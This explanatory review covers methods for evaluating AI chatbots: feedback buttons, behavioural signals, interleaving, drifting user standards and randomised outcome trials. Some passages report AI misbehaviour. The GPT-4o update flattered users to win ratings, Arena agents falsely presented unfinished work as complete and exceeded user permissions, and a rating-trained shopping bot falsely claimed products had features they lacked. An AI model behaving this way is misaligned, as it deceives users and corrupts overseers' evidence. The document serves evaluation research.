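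Written criteria make a judge consider every requirement, including any that both answers fail. They also set a pass mark, which a choice between two answers doesn't have. But a list of criteria usually gives easy and hard requirements equal weight, so a report whose main conclusion is false can still score 95% by meeting the other 19 of 20 requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that models may earn much of their 65% on the easier items, for instance by suggesting promising research directions without designing a workable experiment.

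An experiment could separate the effects of expertise, time and criteria by having experts and laypeople judge the same pairs of answers, with either five minutes or an hour, and with or without a list of criteria. An evaluator could then pay only for what improves the judgements. For example, if laypeople with enough time and a good list judged answers to spreadsheet tasks nearly as well as experts, a company could hire them instead and test far more tasks for the same money.

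Even the best-prepared experts would lack some of the requester's knowledge. A professional grading a sales presentation can tell that the figures are right and the slides are clear, but she can't know that the client rejected the same proposal last year or that the meeting is only ten minutes long. The salesperson knows both, and whether he uses, rewrites or discards the slides is evidence of how useful they are that no outside grader has.

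## User satisfaction and behaviour

The salesperson learns how good his slides are when he tries to use them. Arena voters usually vote after only reading the two answers, before using either, so their votes can't test the fourth premise, that what people prefer on reading is what helps them after use. Companies that run chatbots can see some of what happens next. They can measure *user satisfaction*, a user's own verdict on an answer or a whole session, and record *behavioural signals*, things people do that may show usefulness, such as keeping an answer, editing it or coming back the next day.

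Most signals of user satisfaction and behaviour come from people with a real task, and some are recorded after the person has tried the answer. But they rarely provide a comparison of two answers to the same request, and the same click or visit can have very different causes.

### What users report and what they do

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is the easiest way to collect users' judgments. A salesperson who clicks thumbs-down because a chart won't open is reporting a problem he couldn't have found by reading the answer. But if he clicks two seconds after the answer appears, his click measures perceived quality, as a pairwise vote does. Many people never click, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

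A survey rating at the end of a session, say from one to five, can cover the whole session, including twenty minutes spent getting the model to use the right logo. Ratings have the same problems of scale that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found in grades. They also depend on mood, so a tenant might give two stars to a session that saved them most of an evening.

A company can also estimate satisfaction from the conversation, using a program that detects remarks like "perfect, thanks" or "that's not what I asked". This method includes people who ignore buttons and surveys, and it can track satisfaction turn by turn. It works badly for people who are polite about everything, or who say thank you before they try the answer.

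Behaviour requires no opinion from the user, but someone has to interpret it:

| What the user does | A likely reason | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or copies the answer | She has a use for it | She hasn't checked it yet |
| Edits the answer | It was worth keeping | It contained a serious error |
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The answer helped her see what she wanted |
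| Leaves | She has what she needs | She has given up |
| Returns another day | Earlier answers helped | Her employer pays for no other chatbot |

The size of an edit is also an unreliable measure of how good the answer was. The tenant had to change only one number in her letter, but that number was a legal mistake. Someone else might rewrite three paragraphs just because they sound too formal.

### Two people who leave after one answer

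Suppose two people ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that finds duplicate email addresses. The first pastes it in, sees the duplicates turn red and closes the chat. The second pastes it in, gets an error message and closes the chat to ask a colleague instead. For both sessions, the company records one request, one answer and no rating.

Search companies also find it hard to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Machmouchi, in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, says that one of the main situations that are hard for Bing to interpret is when people leave a page of results without clicking. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) found that satisfaction with a whole search session rose steadily with the number of results that people stayed on for at least a minute, but had no such simple relationship with most measures of effort. People made less effort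 when they found what they wanted at once, or when the results were so bad that they gave up, than they did in between.

Those searchers were Chinese speakers. In earlier work on English-speaking Bing users, effort fell as satisfaction rose, so a company may draw the wrong conclusions if it applies a rule that works for one group of users to another.

More context can help tell the two spreadsheet users apart. The company could check whether the same person asks the same question again within an hour, or ask a random sample of people who left early whether the answer worked.

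### Clicks and interleaved results

The best-studied behavioural method comes from web search, where companies use clicks to compare two ways of ranking pages. The usual A/B test randomly shows each person the results of only one system, while *interleaving* shows everyone a mixture of both. In one common version, a coin toss decides which system goes first, and the two take turns adding their highest-ranked page that isn't on the list yet. The user sees an ordinary list of results, and each click counts for the system that added the page. The system with more clicks wins that search. People click more on pages near the top, but over many searches the coin tosses give both systems an equal share of the best positions.

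*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) explains why interleaving can need far less data than an A/B test. People who find a good page may leave without clicking on anything else. If everyone clicked once and left, an A/B test would record one click per search for both systems and find no difference between them. In an interleaved list, each click goes to one system or the other, so the better system should get more than half. Each person also compares both systems, so differences in how much people click matter less. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2017) puts the gain at up to two orders of magnitude, so an interleaved test may need only a hundredth of the data.

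*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compares interleaving with A/B testing on 29 changes to Airbnb's search ranking. Interleaving was about 50 times faster and agreed with the A/B test on the direction of the effect in 82% of cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 92%, and some of the disagreements may reflect noise in the A/B tests. The comparison measured conversion, meaning whether people took an action such as booking, which is better evidence of usefulness than a click on a promising title.

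The Airbnb researchers also found that interleaving is limited when a system optimises a set of results as a whole. If one system deliberately offers a cheap room, a family house and a flat near the beach, interleaving its results with another system's can break up that selection. The problem is much more severe for chatbots, because the sentences of an answer depend on one another and nobody can sensibly mix two answers line by line. Copilot Arena comes closer to interleaving. A programmer who accepts one of its two suggestions has a real use for it, though she may not have run the code yet.

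All these methods assume that a person is clicking, which is becoming less certain as people use AI agents to search on their behalf. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), a study of 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, found that a single post doesn't reveal whether the agent acted on its own or on a person's instructions. It also found that replacing one group of agents with another in the training data made a simple model of clicks 8.5% worse.

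### Whether satisfied searchers have succeeded

People have no reason to be dissatisfied with a wrong answer if they don't know it is wrong, and research on search engines suggests that they often misjudge their answers on complex tasks. In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012), people looked up answers and said whether they thought they had found the right one, and the researchers then graded the answers. People judged their own results correctly 88% of the time on simple tasks but only 60% of the time on complex ones. Before searching, they had also predicted whether they would succeed, and these predictions were 52% accurate for complex tasks, so doing the search made them only slightly better judges of their own success.

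Success can be hard to detect from behaviour too. *Ordinary Search Engine Users Carrying Out Complex Search Tasks* (2012) compared the best quarter of its searchers with the worst quarter and found no significant difference in any measure of how they used queries. Each group had only 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Other evidence is more encouraging. A review, *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), describes a study by Al-Maskari and colleagues in which better search results were associated with both more success and more satisfaction. However, the researchers measured the quality of the results for standard queries, while the participants typed their own. The review also discusses findings that suggest success and satisfaction may not be directly related, and says effort may explain why. People with poor results may still find the answer by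 trying more queries and reading more useless pages, but the extra effort is likely to make them less satisfied.

*"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) names both kinds of mismatch. The tenant's case was an unsatisfied success. If the man with the shed built it according to last year's rules and never found out, his would be satisfaction with failure.

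Satisfaction helps explain whether people come back. *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use* followed a large group of search engine users over time. Among those with stable habits, changes in satisfaction correlated moderately with changes in how often they returned. A company that wants to keep its users can therefore learn something from either satisfaction or return visits. But people who are satisfied without having found the right answer may also return, so frequent visits are weaker evidence that the answers were right.

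### Rising standards

Satisfaction also depends on what people expected. Wang and Liu note in *Investigating the role of in-situ user expectations in Web search* that people often judge a system against their expectations without being aware of it. If those expectations rise, a model can seem worse without having changed.

Arena's "both are bad" votes show how large this effect can be, because they are verdicts against the voter's own standard, much like a thumbs-down. Their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for unchanged pairs of models in the November 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024 alone the rise was about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not move. (The 95% interval for that change was −1.9 to 1.9 points.)

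The voters themselves seem to have changed. Those whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the trend doesn't seem to come only from more sceptical people joining. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder requests don't seem to explain the whole rise either, because the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the data contain no prompt text and identify voters by network address, which several people may share.

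Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as AI improved. This probably happened gradually, since meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next. The votes can't show whether people demanded more or read more closely and noticed more faults. Closer reading would make the votes better evidence of quality, but higher demands alone would not.

When users' standards rise, the share of "both are bad" votes can hide progress in the models. The researchers estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

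A company can correct for changes in its users, their requests or the way its site works by keeping an unchanged model in use as a reference. Suppose its assistant gets a thumbs-down on 12% of answers in January and 15% in July, so it seems to have become worse. The company also sends a small random share of requests to an old version, whose rate rises from 18% to 25%. That version hasn't changed, so its 7-point rise must come from those other changes. Subtracting it from the assistant's 3-point rise gives −4 points, which suggests the assistant has improved.

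The subtraction assumes that the shift affects both models equally. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models, 17 of which seemed to be getting significantly worse. For each, they estimated the monthly shift from votes on other models and subtracted it. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the drift was common to all the models. They recommend reporting the uncorrected figure as well, because if people need more from a model than they did a year ago, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

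### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of user feedback happened within days, and a reference model would not have prevented it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

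In training, OpenAI rates answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

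OpenAI then ran A/B tests of the update with a small number of users. These tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

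The agreement between thumbs ratings, pairwise comparisons and how long people kept chatting was weaker evidence of usefulness than it seemed, because flattery can raise all three. OpenAI also trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings and then used ratings to check the result, so a model that had learned to please people without helping them would have passed the check.

It is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company doesn't report results from removing only the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test.

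User feedback also helped reveal the mistake. OpenAI monitored this feedback, early usage and internal signals, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since committed to letting testers' judgements block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

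OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people come to regret, but it may not help when they never discover the harm. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, higher ratings for a sycophantic chatbot came with no lasting benefit.

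### Upvotes and stated preferences

Upvotes are another behavioural signal, and they can reflect different qualities from those people favour in a direct comparison. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes, so that answers to popular questions had no advantage. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level.

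The models added claims, evidence and explicit reasoning to increase engagement. On the real sites, answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. A program trained on the models' answers to predict engagement achieved a rank correlation of 0.95 on other machine-written answers, but −0.07 on real answers, which is no better than guessing.

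Most of the study therefore compares upvotes with what language models associate with engagement, not with what people say they prefer. A small test measured stated preferences more directly by showing 100 people a machine-written answer beside a real one from the same level and asking which they would rather like or endorse. The machine-written answer won 60.4% of 134 comparisons, although people judged the real answer more human-looking in 93.3% of them. After the researchers revised the machine-written answers to remove excessive explanation, they won 67.4% of 132 comparisons, but the increase could be due to chance.

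People thus tended to choose answers in a style that gets slightly fewer upvotes on the real sites. This may be because they read both answers in the test, while forum readers stop at whatever catches their eye. But nobody posted the machine-written answers, so those might have done well there too. Researchers could test this by posting the compared answers and counting the upvotes. Even then, most upvotes would come from readers who hadn't asked the question, many of whom wouldn't plan to use the answer.

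When Zhang and colleagues asked four models to rank real answers to the same question, the average correlation between the models' rankings and upvotes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. Predicting upvotes is a different task from recognising a satisfied user, but a company that uses a language model to estimate satisfaction should check the estimates against its users' own ratings before relying on them.

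### What Arena measures in agent sessions

Arena now uses several of these signals itself. In its Agent Mode, a visitor gives a single model a whole job, such as building a website, and the model works through it with tools like web search and a command line. Visitors gave it 160,480 tasks in one week, according to Arena's original description of the method from June 2026. There is no second answer to vote on, so the ranking uses four signals, which Arena's documentation of November 2026 defines roughly as follows:

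| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's final click on a task approves or disapproves of the work |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user writes more praise than complaint during a task |
| Steerability | Whether the model's next response after a correction satisfies the user |
| Bash reliability | How few retries the model needs after a command fails through its own mistake |

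Task completion is essentially a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for a whole job. Arena estimates praise and steerability from the conversation. It measures bash reliability from the computer where the model runs its commands, so a model can't improve that score by pleasing the user. The June version also penalised models for trying to use tools that don't exist.

For each signal, Arena calculates how much better or worse a model does than the average model. If users confirm 66% of tasks with one model and 60% with the average model, the first model's score for task completion is +6 points. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four signal scores. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and doesn't reveal their names, so a model can't score well just by attracting easier tasks or more enthusiastic users.

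Comparing models over the same period also cancels out much of the effect of any rise in users' standards, because the same users rate all the models. But the average changes when models join. Arena points out that adding a strong model lowers the other models' scores even if they perform as before. A model's June and November scores are therefore hard to compare without a fixed reference.

Random assignment can't ensure that equally many users of each model give feedback. Suppose model A succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks and model B at 50, and half of the successful users of each click "approve". Half of A's unsuccessful users click "disapprove", but B's failures are so bad that only a fifth of its unsuccessful users do, and the rest leave. A then has 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, or 60% approval, while B has 25 and 10, or 71%. A score that counts only tasks with a click would rank B above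 A, even though B succeeded less often.

Steerability has a related problem, because it covers only cases where a user corrects the model. A careless model could score higher than a careful one because users also correct it for small slips that are easy to fix, while the careful model may need correcting only on the hardest problems.

Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents usually attempt every part of a request but sometimes leave a part incomplete and present the whole job as done, which it calls "bluffing". A separate Alignment Index now tracks these false claims, along with actions that go beyond what the user allowed and statements wrongly attributed to the user. Agent Mode recorded more than 50,000 downloads in the week Arena described, but a download doesn't show that the work is finished, because people often have to download a file to find out whether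 it works.

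## Measured outcomes

Researchers can find out whether a model's answers helped by giving people a task with a checkable result and recording who succeeds and how long they take. These measures are the most direct test of the fourth premise, that the answers people prefer are also the ones that help. Many trials have tested whether AI helps people, but very few can show whether preference votes rank models correctly by usefulness.

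### With a model, without one, or with another

Some trials randomly assign people to work with or without a model, which shows whether the model helps. Others randomly assign people to different models, which shows which model helps more. Only trials that compare models can test a preference ranking directly, because a ranking contains no information about how people would do without a model.

Suppose one trial finds that people finish their work 10% faster with model A than without it, and another finds a gain of 20% for model B. Votes that favour A could still be right, because the second trial may have used easier tasks or less experienced people. To find out which model helps more, someone would have to test both on the same tasks, with people randomly assigned to one model or the other.

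A trial that compares how well people do with two good models usually has to be large, because the models differ less from each other than either differs from no help. If 66% of people solve a problem with model A and 63% with model B, the trial needs about 4,000 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Programmers with seven models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models that are now long out of date. 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each worked with one model or with none. Some models suggested code as the person typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The models didn't have access to the task descriptions, so the programmers had to explain what they wanted. A task counted as complete when the code passed automatic tests.

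People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The results for three types of model, two of them versions of Meta's CodeLlama, were:

| Model | Change in time per task | Typed-in suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, smaller | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, larger | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

Programmers accepted the fewest suggestions from the larger CodeLlama and rated it lowest, although they worked faster with it than with the smaller one. With the chat versions, they worked 22.8% faster using the larger model than using the smaller one (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Their comments suggest that they disliked the larger model because its suggestions often had little to do with the surrounding code and its chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5.

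Mozannar and colleagues give only thin evidence for their conclusion that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. The table contains three pairs of models. Acceptance rates and helpfulness ratings both put two of the pairs in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least that well half the time. In the third pair, programmers accepted 5% of one model's suggestions and 9% of the other's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Each programmer also used only one model, so these preferences weren't pairwise votes.

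The experiment also tracked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, a behavioural signal that fitted the outcomes better. The researchers checked this because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly and then delete it. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama was kept more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, in line with the time saved.

### Votes and results on the same pair of answers

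*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested votes more directly. In the study, 126 people worked on mathematics problems and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by a language model. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. People first voted for the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator for mathematics and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

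A statistical model combined accuracy and speed to estimate which plan helped more, adjusting for each person's skill. Without that adjustment, a poor plan could look good because strong solvers happened to get it. The plan with more votes was more helpful for 52% of the mathematics problems and 56% of the trivia questions. If the 300 questions were split evenly between the two subjects, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither is clearly better than chance.

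These figures probably understate how well people chose. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful. If their labels were right 70% of the time, voters who picked the truly better plan 60% of the time would match the labels in only 54% of cases, about what the experiment found. But 60% would still be poor for people who were about to use one of the plans themselves.

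A second comparison, which doesn't use the labels, is between people randomly assigned the plan they had voted for and people randomly assigned the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. If votes had reflected what suited each voter, people should have done better with the plan they had preferred.

One mathematics problem asks how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game. Most people voted for a plan that works with totals for all 15 games. The other plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, which leaves 9 points, or three three-point shots. Both plans are valid, but everyone who used the second got the right answer, compared with 30% of those who used the first, which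 leaves more room for mistakes.

The researchers examined failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most people had carried out a correct step badly rather than followed a wrong one. Voters can check whether a step is correct by reading it, but it's much harder for them to foresee where someone will make a mistake following it.

Thousands of votes could rank models correctly even if each were only slightly more accurate than chance, but voters in this experiment shared some tastes. They preferred plans with fewer steps in both trivia and mathematics. Shorter plans helped people with trivia but made no detectable difference in mathematics. A model that wrote shorter mathematics plans could therefore have gained votes without helping anyone more.

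The result may not extend to ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers told the models not to reveal answers, so people had to do the work themselves, whereas a chatbot would normally solve the problem. Voters also had to predict how a plan would work in practice, which is harder than judging a finished poem or a running program. Because the experiment compared plans rather than models, it can't show whether a leaderboard built from these votes would have been wrong.

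### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

A more recent trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two current models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

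Fable 5 topped Arena's overall ranking in September 2026, so votes and outcomes put these two models in the same order. This is weak evidence that votes measure usefulness, because the order of a single pair would match by chance half the time, and newer models usually do better on both measures. A manager who knows from the trial that one model gets an engineer to the same point in 4.4 hours instead of eight can work out how much to pay for it, at least for similar work, but can't work that out from a lead of 50 rating points.

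None of these trials has close to enough data to test a ranking properly. That would take measured outcomes for perhaps ten models on a range of tasks, along with votes on the same models and tasks.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Trials that compare people with and without a model can show how well people judge the help they got. One example is METR's best-known trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

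Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

These developers knew the subject, chose the tasks and had used the answers, so they were better placed to judge usefulness than someone who votes after reading. They still got the direction of the effect wrong, probably because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to imagine how long the other way would have taken.

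The mistake may not affect comparisons between models. If people overestimate every model's time savings by the same amount, they will still rank the models correctly. The trial is therefore strong evidence against treating users' satisfaction as proof that a model helps, but much weaker evidence against using votes to rank models. Becker and colleagues also caution that the slowdown may be specific to experts working on large projects they know very well.

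### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a larger version of the study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

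Some refused to take part for this reason, though lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the group without AI.

A trial can miss almost any benefit of AI if developers withhold tasks from it. A developer might have ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and ten that take ten hours each alone but two with AI. Using AI on everything would cut her total from 120 hours to 40. If she enters only the first ten tasks because she doesn't want to do the others without AI, the trial will show no time savings.

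This problem may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also warns that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, or ran several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how much time each task had taken. Giving everyone the same task and an AI model, as in the trial of Fable 5, avoids the problems of participants holding tasks back and refusing to work without AI. But such a trial doesn't measure people's performance on their own work, or what they could do without AI.

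Surveys are an easier alternative, but they depend on the kind of estimate that the first trial showed to be unreliable. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had the earlier result in mind.

### Medical decisions by members of the public

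People can also fail to benefit from a model that can give the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a short scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use anything they normally would at home, which was mostly web search. Doctors had decided the correct answers in advance.

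The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average when given the full scenario directly. People using the models chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, and were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points in how often people chose the right action, but it rules out a large benefit.

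For GPT-4o, the figures show where the help was lost:

1. Given the whole scenario, the model named at least one relevant condition 94.7% of the time.
2. In conversation with a participant, it did so 65.7% of the time. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information.
3. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answer less than 35% of the time. The models usually suggested several conditions, most of them wrong, and people weren't much good at picking out the right ones.

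In one pair of conversations, two people described almost the same terrible headache to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care, which was correct, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A rater judging either answer alone, without knowing the scenario, would have had little reason to suspect a crucial fact was missing.

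A vote on answers to a complete, well-written description of symptoms would mostly measure how well a model answers when it has the information it needs. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so their votes partly reflect how well a model handles the information people give it. But they vote before making any decision, so their votes don't measure how well people use the answer, and a large part of the benefit disappeared at that step. A model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might help people more than a model with greater medical knowledge.

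The trial also asked people afterwards whether they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. GPT-4o's users were more likely to do so than the control group, while users of the other two models were about as likely. A company that relied on these answers would have judged GPT-4o the most useful of the three, even though the trial did not detect better decisions with any of them.

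The participants weren't ill, and people with a frightening headache of their own might describe it more fully or take advice more seriously. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine already works fairly well. A model might be more useful for a rare disease.

### Rating an answer after learning what happened

Measuring outcomes is often expensive, and people's first impressions can be wrong. A compromise is to ask people to rate an answer after they find out what it led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested these hindsight ratings with 200 people and a simulated online shop.

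Each person shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The product details were hidden, so shoppers had to ask a chatbot about them. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

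Half of the participants used a model trained to earn good ratings straight after a conversation, and the other half used a model trained on ratings that took the consequences into account. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

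| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew how their purchases had turned out, they rated the two models almost equally. The difference was 0.05 points, which is well within chance with about 100 people per model. When they rated the models again after learning the outcome, they clearly favoured the one that had led to better purchases.

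The experiment shows that immediate ratings can miss a serious difference between two models, but not how often they do so for the models that companies release. The researchers had trained one of the models specifically to please people in the moment, and it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Buyers had no other source of information, so they couldn't detect the false claims. Both models were small by current standards, and a language model, not people, supplied the ratings used in training.

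Liang and colleagues' method trains a model this way without waiting for real consequences. A second language model simulates what would happen after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the result. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can no longer get a good rating by promising an 8K television that doesn't exist. In the simulated shop, the true features of every product were available. Simulating whether a landlord will return a deposit would be much harder, and errors in the prediction would make the ratings less accurate.

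Hindsight works well when the consequence is plain and the answer clearly caused it. A buyer who asked for 8K and got 4K knows what went wrong. The developers in METR's study gave their estimates after finishing the tasks but were still badly mistaken, because finishing didn't tell them how long the work would have taken without AI. In the museum experiment on translation, people were no less willing to use the translator again after learning they had been misled than after encountering clumsy wording.

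People rating in hindsight can also give good advice a low rating because of bad luck, such as the tenant's landlord going bankrupt, or give a reckless stock tip a high rating because the price happened to rise. These errors mostly average out over many people if the luck is independent of the model.

### What outcomes cost and what they leave out

In its first trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks of about two hours each. Their pay alone came to roughly $74,000, and the interval for the effect still ran from 2% to 39%. The experiment with plans cost much less, $4,000, because its tasks took three minutes or less. Researchers can test more people with short tasks, but they learn little about projects that last for weeks.

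Outcome studies also take time to publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but the paper appeared in February 2026, when none of the three models was still among the best. They note that newer models may do better, but it is unclear whether improvements on medical tests will benefit real users. METR avoided much of this delay in its trial of Fable 5 by publishing a pilot quickly, a sensible choice when models change every few months.

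How much a model helps depends on the person and the task as well as the model. In an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers using AI solved data-reorganising problems 26.3% faster but took 11.4% longer on algorithmic puzzles. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Becker and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which less experienced workers gained the most. Results measured on students may therefore not apply to experts.

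Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release a matching amount of new software. Counting lines of code would make the tools look far more valuable than counting finished programs. Time can also mislead, because two tasks that take equally long don't always produce equally good work. Some of METR's developers reported that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI.

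Choosing when to measure can be just as hard. A student who does her algebra homework with a model that gives complete solutions may get better homework marks than a classmate whose model only gives hints, and then do worse in an exam that both sit without help. A trial that ended with the homework would favour the model that gives solutions, which would be the right result if she only needed to hand something in that evening, but the wrong one if she wanted to learn algebra.

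Some goals have no outcome that anyone else could record. For example, a woman may ask a model to help her think through whether her father should move into a care home. How happy he is there would not show whether the conversation helped her, and nobody can see how the other choice would have gone. The best evidence is her own opinion of the conversation, on the day or a year later.

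## Choosing and combining signals

Measuring outcomes for every new model would cost too much, so evaluators mostly have to predict them from cheaper signals like votes. An evaluator with money left over can add another signal, such as satisfaction ratings, expert grades or automatic tests. The signal that predicts outcomes best on its own isn't always the best one to add, because it may repeat what the votes already show.

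### How much a second signal adds

*Incremental validity* is how much better an evaluator can predict a criterion after adding a signal to those already in use. Let r₁ be the correlation between votes and the outcome, r₂ the correlation between the added signal and the outcome, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two signals. If the evaluator weights the signals in the best possible way, the share of the variation in outcomes that they predict together is

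R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that votes correlate 0.5 with the outcome, so that they predict 0.25 of the variation on their own. The evaluator can afford one more signal, and both candidates correlate 0.4 with the outcome:

- A satisfaction rating correlates 0.7 with votes. R² rises to (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.28)/0.51, or about 0.255.
- A correctness check correlates 0.1 with votes. R² rises to (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.04)/0.99, or about 0.37.

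The correctness check adds about 25 times as much as the rating does, because its errors differ from those of the votes. A confident, friendly answer with a wrong number may win the vote and also get a good rating, so the rating can't expose the mistake, but checking the number with a calculator can.

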